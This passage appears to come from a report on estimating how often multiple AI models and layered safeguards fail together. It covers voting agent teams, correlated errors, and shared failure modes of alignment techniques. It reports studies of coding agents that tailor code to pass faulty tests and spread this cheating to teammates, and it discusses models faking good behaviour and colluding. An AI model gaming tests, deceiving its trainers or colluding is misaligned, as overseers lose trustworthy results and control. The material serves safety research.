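The staged method could also be extended to pairs of models by ranking prompts by the length of the shorter of the two answers, since both answers exceed 20,000 tokens only if the shorter one does. Eshra and colleagues estimate rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same distribution of prompts. Without a run of the extended method, the joint rate could be anything from zero to 0.034%. If the failures were independent, it would be about 0.0004%.

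### Kinds of failure that nobody has sampled

The Good–Turing estimate uses a sample of failures to estimate the share of all failures that belong to kinds not yet seen. This share is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures in the sample. If 12 kinds appear only once among the 200 representative failures of A, about 6% of A's failures are of unseen kinds. B's failure rate on inputs where A fails would then be between 28%, if B shares none of those unseen failures, and 34%, if it shares all of them, before sampling error. This estimate also requires a representative sample, so it does not work for a search that avoids whole regions of inputs, or for kinds of input that people have not yet begun to send.

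Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that a model open to every possible task will keep producing new kinds of failure, because tasks, tools, data formats and sources of knowledge can vary without limit. Some of these failures will need new remedies, so no finite set of remedies can cover every kind. This conclusion depends on new kinds of failure never running out, which is plausible for a general-purpose assistant but which they do not prove.

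They also estimate how quickly the discovery of new kinds of failure slows. They assume that the number of known kinds grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the growth rate they use for planning, finding five more kinds means examining about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more means examining about 220 times as many.

These multiples are uncertain because they come from published lists of 8 to 20 error categories, and the researchers who compiled the lists chose how finely to divide the errors. No study has yet tracked how the number of kinds grows as failures accumulate in one fixed setting. Arbuzov and colleagues mention another pattern, common in counts of distinct words, in which the number of kinds grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures. Under that pattern, going from 10 kinds to 15 would take only 2.25 times as many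 failures.

They expect the list of ways A fails to stop growing in a narrow application, such as reviewing one country's contracts with fixed tools and a fixed collection of documents. A developer there could hope to collect most of them and test B on each. A new tool, a new group of users or a new source of documents can make the list grow again.

Williams and colleagues describe the same limit for their simulations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting them could help, but not if the risk comes from a new ability that was never used in past conversations. If a developer gives A and B the same new tool, past conversations contain no failures of either model with that tool, so they can't be used to estimate either factor of the joint failure rate.

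## Teams of language-model agents under uncertain use

When joint failures are too rare or too new to count, a developer can calculate a range for a system's failure rate from tests of its parts and stated assumptions about the rest. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for a team of agents that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the official hazard statements.

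The researchers replaced the third agent with three agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers. The system kept each hazard statement that at least two of the three reported. An answer counted as a failure unless its statements matched the official record exactly.

### From separate tests to a range for the vote

The calculation first divides inputs into kinds, here substances with a single hazard statement and substances with two or more. It then estimates a range of failure rates for each model on each kind. The estimates are Bayesian, so they combine test results with a prior, an assumption about the failure rate made before testing. Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the calculation with 32 priors and took the lowest and highest estimates as the range, following a method for single models from *A Hierarchical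 Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). A wide range means the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The range is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the possibility that the test inputs were unusually easy or hard.

The next step allows for shared failures by adding a parameter γ, the fraction of the strongest model's failures that come from a cause affecting all three models at once. If that model fails on 2% of inputs and γ is 0.25, all three fail together on 0.5% of inputs for this reason. The calculation treats their remaining failures as independent.

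The voter, meaning the rule that combines the answers, may also fail. If Φ is the probability that at least two models fail and *v* is the voter's own failure rate, the system's failure rate on one kind of input is

*v* + (1 − *v*)Φ

Adding models can lower Φ but can never bring the total below *v*.

The last step averages across the kinds of input, weighting each by its share of use (the operational profile). If a log of *M* past inputs contains *m* of one kind, the method puts that kind's share between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). The developer chooses *s*, often 2, to control how quickly this range narrows as the log grows. With *s* = 2, a kind that never appeared in 100 logged inputs could still make up about 2% of use. Tunctürk and colleagues had no log, so they assumed that 20% of substances have one hazard statement and 80% have more.

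Their main result for the vote takes only a few lines to reproduce. It assumes that γ is 0 and *v* is 0.1%. On substances with two or more statements, the highest estimated failure rates are 2.60% for GPT-5-mini (*a*), 12.91% for Gemini (*b*) and 43.69% for Qwen (*c*). The probability that at least two fail is

*ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc* = 0.00336 + 0.01136 + 0.05640 − 0.00293 = 0.0682

The first three terms each count the case where all the models fail, and the last term corrects for this. Including the voter gives 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0682, or 0.0691. The same steps give 0.0336 for substances with one statement, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.0336 + 0.8 × 0.0691 = 0.062. Starting from the lowest estimates gives 0.036.

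The vote's failure rate is therefore between 3.6% and 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. Most of the vote's failures come from the term *bc*, which covers cases where the two weaker models outvote the best one. Voting protected against choosing a bad model, since Gemini alone fails on 8.2% to 12.6% of inputs and Qwen on 34% to 38%. But as with votes among generated programs, it had no clear advantage over the best single choice.

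A less reliable voter that failed on 5% of inputs would remove most of the remaining benefit, raising the system's range to between 8.3% and 10.8%, close to Gemini's. Uncertainty about use matters less in this example. If the share of single-statement substances could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the vote's range would widen to roughly 2.9% to 6.7%.

### Nine substances, 267 runs

These narrow ranges come from only nine substances, which the researchers did not choose at random. Each model read each page ten times, and three of the 270 runs were lost to server errors. No model failed on the two substances with a single statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

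Qwen failed all ten times on each of three substances and never on the other four, so its ten readings of a page gave no more information than one. Gemini's seven failures were all on one substance.

Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis counting each substance once, as a failure if the model failed on most of its runs:

| | Range, counting runs | Range, counting substances |
|---|---|---|
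| GPT-5-mini | 0.05%–3.6% | 0.4%–34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2%–12.6% | 12%–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34%–38% | 33%–56% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6%–6.2% | 4.8%–41% |

The ranges for the vote and the best model barely touched before but now overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which is more reliable.

Ordinary upper bounds widen just as much. GPT-5-mini had no failures in 70 runs on substances with several statements. If those runs were independent trials, its failure rate on such substances would be at most 4.2%, at 95% confidence. But the runs covered only seven substances, and counting each substance as one trial raises the bound to 35%. Even that bound requires the seven to be a random sample.

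Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If *c* is the correlation between two runs on the same input, *N* runs are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With *c* = 0 they are worth *N*, and with *c* = 1, as for Qwen, they are worth one. For any value in between, the total can never exceed 1/*c*, however often the tester repeats the input.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the correlation *c* between a model's repeated judgments of the same item, using seven models that judged whether an answer matched a reference. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *c* ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments of one item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. They also tested a common method that estimates error rates without human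 labels by assuming that repeated judgments are independent. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings because it counted a model's agreement with itself as evidence of accuracy.

Different questions can also repeat much of the same information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When each 100-problem test used 100 templates, the standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

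The loss depends on how alike the grouped questions are. Drawing all 40 programming tasks from two software projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for similarity within each group. Qiu found that they work poorly with very few groups, which is the case with seven substances.

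Repeated runs on one input show how much a model's answers to it vary, which matters for a system that will receive that input again. They provide little information about performance on new inputs, which is needed to estimate how often models will fail together in use.

### Three expected joint failures, none observed

If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three of the 70 rounds on substances with several statements (70 × 0.10 × 0.43), but they never failed together. If the rounds were also independent of each other, the chance of seeing no joint failures would be about 5%, which might look like evidence that the two models usefully fail on different inputs.

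But Qwen failed in every run on its three difficult substances, so either all seven of Gemini's failures would coincide with Qwen's or none would, depending on whether Gemini's one difficult substance was among those three. It was one of the other four, so none did. The predicted three is the weighted average of seven and zero. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, the chance of no overlap was 4/7, so the result is very weak evidence about dependence. The error correlation ρ was about −0.29, but it would have been about +0.38 if Gemini's difficult substance had been one of Qwen's three.

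The vote failed once in 90 rounds, when a server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone. Each statement then needed the support of both remaining models, and one of them omitted a statement. The calculation leaves out this cause of failure, and testing only the three models' accuracy would not have revealed the weakness.

### Borrowing γ from engineering

There are too few joint failures to estimate γ from the data, so Tunctürk and colleagues treat it as an assumption and vary it. Raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the top of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, which seems to suggest that dependence hardly matters.

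This reassurance is misleading. About nine tenths of the increase comes from single-statement substances, on which no model failed, so the increase depends mainly on the priors. γ also applies only to failures of the strongest model, which rarely fails. It cannot represent a cause shared by the two weaker models, whose joint failures mostly determine the result. If Gemini failed only where Qwen also did, the vote would fail at least as often as Gemini alone, on about 8% to 13% of inputs.

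γ is adapted from the beta factor, which engineers use for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, the beta factor is almost equal to ρ. The international safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. These are far below the correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between image networks, so an engineering default is a poor guide for neural networks.

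Even for industrial equipment, the usual beta factors may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. The number of common-cause failures varied greatly between installations, and some had none for certain types of equipment.

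The estimates also depend on how engineers count failures. In one group of sensors, 54 had dangerous failures, 13 of them in three common-cause events that affected nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. Another standard formula treats every common-cause event as a failure of two sensors and gives 13%.

When a joint failure has never occurred, the prior determines most of the estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* considers a system with four identical components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 affected one component and one affected two. The estimated probability that a failure affects all four components is 0.1% with a prior based on expert expectations, and 2.5% with a prior that treats failures of one, two, three or four components as equally likely. The paper calls this variation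 "somewhat alarming" and recommends reporting a range across several priors, as Tunctürk and colleagues do.

More years of operation do not necessarily make common-cause failure parameters easier to estimate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that American nuclear plants recorded 25 complete common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 but only two from 2017 to 2020. They expect estimation to become harder as data become scarcer. They also find that the share of failures affecting several components depends on the cause, with initial estimates for environmental causes two to three times the general average. A single γ for a team of models would likewise hide variation between inputs.

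### When agents read one another's work

Hauge and colleagues leave out cascading failures, in which one component's failure changes the conditions for others and makes them fail too. The usual common-cause models do not fit these well. In the hazard-page tests, every model received a saved copy of the correct page and answered separately, so one model's mistake could not influence another. In the full system, all three would depend on the page the first agent found, so a wrong page could mislead them all.

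Agents that share their work can also pass on behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so every correct program failed a test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

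Agents in a team could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Seeing the cheat explains at most part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) to cheat. Teammates may also cheat on the same problems because those problems make every agent more likely to cheat, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

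Later experiments avoid both difficulties by giving agents the same instructions and problems and changing only the record. With one accepted cheat added to the record, the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, rose from 44% to 96%. The gpt-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time without that cheat in the record and 86% of the time with it, while the rate for gpt-5.6-terra was 17% without it and 58% with it.

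This can undermine independence, as the gpt-4.1 figures show. If two agents each cheat independently on 9% of problems, both cheat on 0.8%. Suppose instead that the second always reads the first one's work, and cheats 86% of the time after an accepted cheat and 9% otherwise. Both then cheat on 7.7% of problems, and ρ rises from 0 to about 0.6, although neither model has changed.

In one experiment, rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The record still contained the code that passed the test. A reviewer that catches nearly every cheat can therefore leave later agents more likely to cheat, unless someone also removes the rejected work from view.

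Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads also depends on the input.

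Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record within the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). This difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

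Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents built on small open models could induce reward hacking in stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in their experiments.

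Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. So the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread between agents in ordinary use, or whether honest mistakes spread as easily.

Studies of debate suggest that communication also makes ordinary errors more dependent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered questions and then either debated or reconsidered their answers alone. After twelve rounds, the debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone. The difference remained on questions where the agents initially disagreed, so the questions' shared difficulty does not fully explain it. Debate may still improve accuracy if the agents converge on the right answer, but voting afterwards adds almost nothing.

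*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) finds that agents' successes and failures often coincide more when they debate or work in a chain than when they answer separately. These correlations are much stronger on some benchmarks than on others, so correlations measured on one set of questions may not hold on another.

An agent in a team takes its teammates' output as part of its input, so its operational profile changes whenever a teammate's behaviour does. Testing each agent separately leaves out the inputs on which Vaid's agents cheated most. A developer would need to test the agents with the files and messages they will share in use, including some that already contain a teammate's failure. If the agents are meant to check each other, collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' at least prevents one agent's mistake from influencing the other votes.

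## Shared failure modes among layers of AI safety techniques

Safety techniques meant to prevent a catastrophe are hard to test together, because the catastrophe has never happened and there are no joint failures to count. Developers combine such techniques so that if one fails, another may work, an approach known as defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) try to reason about how much the techniques' failures would overlap. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

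### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques that try to make an AI system safe through its training or design:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the raters with a model that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
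- Debate trains two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then uses the results to train stronger ones.
- Representation engineering finds the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alters it.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

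They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They picked seven that could affect very different techniques. For each of the 49 pairs of technique and failure mode, they asked what the technique relies on and whether the failure mode would remove it. They based some answers on experiments but most on argument.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat |
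|---|---|
| The system generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| The system learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
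| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes the system misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment) | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not or cannot pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |

These entries follow the paper's written analysis. Its summary table rates iterated amplification more favourably, listing it as safe from both faked good behaviour and collusion.

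RLHF takes its feedback directly from people, so the model has no second AI system to collude with. In RLAIF, one model grades another, and the two might collude to let bad answers through. Debate relies on each model exposing the other's errors, so collusion would remove the safeguard.

Dung and Mai argue that a model could fake good behaviour to earn high ratings during RLHF and then act differently after release. Representation engineering begins only after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that was already deceptive might produce misleading results there too. They exempt debate because mathematical results show that honest arguments can win under idealised conditions, and an opponent could then expose the deception. This exemption is less secure than it looks in the table, because two deceptive models might have good reason to collude and debate has no defence against that.

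### What Dung and Mai conclude

Of the seven techniques, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation need the fewest resources to use, and they share five of the seven failure modes. All three adjust a network that has already learned most of its abilities, and assume that judging work is easier than doing it. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries a high risk. They would often prioritise a technique that fails under different conditions, even if it fails more often.

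They also suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all of the failure modes. Here they treat faked good behaviour as the only weakness of representation engineering. Earlier in the paper, however, they say dangerous generalisation is also a key failure mode, because training on a model's internal activity may teach the model to hide deception better. Debate is also vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so the two still share a failure mode.

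Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and they stress that both lists are only samples. They left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the listed techniques. Some of the seven techniques may also be hard to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas the techniques that need fewer resources add alignment afterwards.

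Counting the shared failure modes in the table cannot give a joint failure rate, because the "non-negligible chance" of failing that defines a failure mode could be 5% or 95%, and the table doesn't show how likely each condition is to arise. One shared condition may matter more than the other six together.

### One condition that defeats three layers

Suppose three safety layers each fail in 1% of cases, independently of one another. All three then fail together once in a million cases. Now add a condition that arises once in a thousand cases and defeats every layer. If *c* is the probability of the condition and *q* is each layer's failure rate without it,

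P(all three fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

Each layer's own failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but the joint failure rate rises a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand. The error correlation ρ between any two layers is only 0.09. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same kind of calculation for two protective barriers.

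Routine tests that never include the condition would not reveal it. In 100,000 such tests, each layer would fail about 1,000 times and each pair would fail together about ten times, as independence predicts. There is a 90% chance that no test would make all three fail together. Running more tests of the same kind would only strengthen the apparent evidence that the layers are independent.

If a condition depended on the individual input and occurred in one case in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 real cases would have a 95% chance of including it. But most of Dung and Mai's conditions apply to a whole system. Whether a new model has learned to fake good behaviour, for example, doesn't vary between conversations, so a million test questions put to that model amount to a single trial of whether the condition arises. Measuring a condition that affects one model in a thousand would take thousands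 of separately developed models.

Changing the assumptions shows which improvements would help:

| Arrangement | All layers fail together |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared condition | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers, and the condition defeats all of them | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with each layer ten times more reliable in other cases | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with a fourth layer of the same kind | 1 in 1,000 |
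| The same, with a fourth layer that fails half the time, whether or not the condition is present | 1 in 2,000 |
| Three layers, and the condition gives each a separate 50% chance of failing | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three layers, and the condition gives each a separate 10% chance of failing | 1 in 500,000 |

A poor fourth layer that the condition does not affect helps more than a good one that shares the weakness, which supports Dung and Mai's advice about research priorities. The last two rows show that a failure mode shared by all three layers could make joint failure 125 times as common or only twice as common, depending on probabilities that Dung and Mai's table leaves out.

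### The case for layering

Even when the shared condition defeats every layer, three layers are much better than one. A single layer fails in 1.1% of cases, and all three fail together in 0.1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the benefit of adding layer B to layer A as

P(A fails) × (1 − P(B fails | A fails))

This is greater than zero whenever B catches anything that A misses. Correlation reduces the benefit, but only complete overlap removes it.

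Layers that work in different ways may have fewer failures in common. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automatic checks on actions that AI agents propose. The number of dangerous actions missed by both a set of fixed rules and an AI judge was about what would be expected if their errors were independent. For two AI judges, the number was nearly five times what independence would predict. Yang does not consider independence established even for the first pair, and nobody was trying to defeat the checks.

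For catastrophic failures, testing whether layers fail independently would take about as much data as testing the whole system, and that data does not exist. Reasoning about how the layers work can still rule out particular shared causes. For example, one layer might be a model's training to refuse dangerous chemistry questions, and another might be a supplier's check on who is ordering the chemicals. If the model deceived its raters during training, that would not weaken the supplier's check. Butler and Finelli argue similarly that physical faults can be treated as independent when components have separate housings and power supplies.

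An argument that relies on safeguards failing independently has to trace each possible cause of failure through every layer, because safeguards that look different can depend on the same thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that people who recommend layering usually infer independence from how different the safeguards look, without measuring it. They tested seven safeguards around one language model and found that the safeguards' failures were correlated. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would predict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that independence "must be investigated rather than inferred" from the number of checks or institutions.

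### Failure modes missing from the list

An argument of this kind covers only the causes that someone has thought of. Dung and Mai's list includes emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Dung and Mai judge that it could defeat four of their seven techniques, but a list drawn up a year earlier would probably have left it out.

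A small chance of such an omission can account for most of the estimated joint failure rate. Suppose a developer argues that three layers are independent and fail together once in a million cases, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has overlooked a condition like the one above and the layers actually fail together once in a thousand cases. The expected joint failure rate is then about 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or eleven in a million. About nine tenths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Statistical estimates of unseen kinds of failure don't help, because they need a sample of past failures.

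Ruling out known shared causes does lower the risk, so the argument from mechanisms still has some value. But given this objection, such an argument can rarely justify a risk estimate as low as one in a million.

### Layered safeguards in published safety cases

Industries such as aviation set out arguments of this kind in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that AI developers could also use safety cases, and that "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defence may be advisable. It also warns that a safety case may leave out important threats.

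AI companies have begun to adopt both defence in depth and safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth that combines alignment training, sandboxes that contain a model, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. These layers work in different ways, which suggests some differences in how they fail but doesn't show how large those differences are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

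Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports from testing that probes that read a model's internal activity complement separate classifiers that screen its conversations, because each appears to detect things the other cannot. This is evidence that the two layers do not fail on all the same inputs, but not that their errors are independent. Two layers can each catch some of the other's misses and still fail together far more often than independent layers would.

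Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists several protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers that block answers in real time, monitoring of conversations afterward, and vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

At that time, a single setting had already disabled two of these layers for one group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag intended only for internal use turned off the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, along with the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. About 50,000 people had access. Outside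 vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

This was a common-mode failure. Better classifiers would not have prevented it, because the classifiers weren't running. Testing them on dangerous questions would not have revealed it either. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, and staff found no clear misuse in the 92 flagged transcripts they read. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

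The February report did not consider the contractor platforms as a possible route to misuse. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, and says the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of dependence explicit in its separate argument about misaligned models. One of the argument's eight main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", so the conclusion depends partly on the list of threats being complete enough. The stated limitations include that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, which is close to one of Dung and Mai's shared failure modes. As a partial remedy for incomplete lists, the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that outside experts could write a competing "risk case" for reviewers to read alongside the developer's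 safety case.
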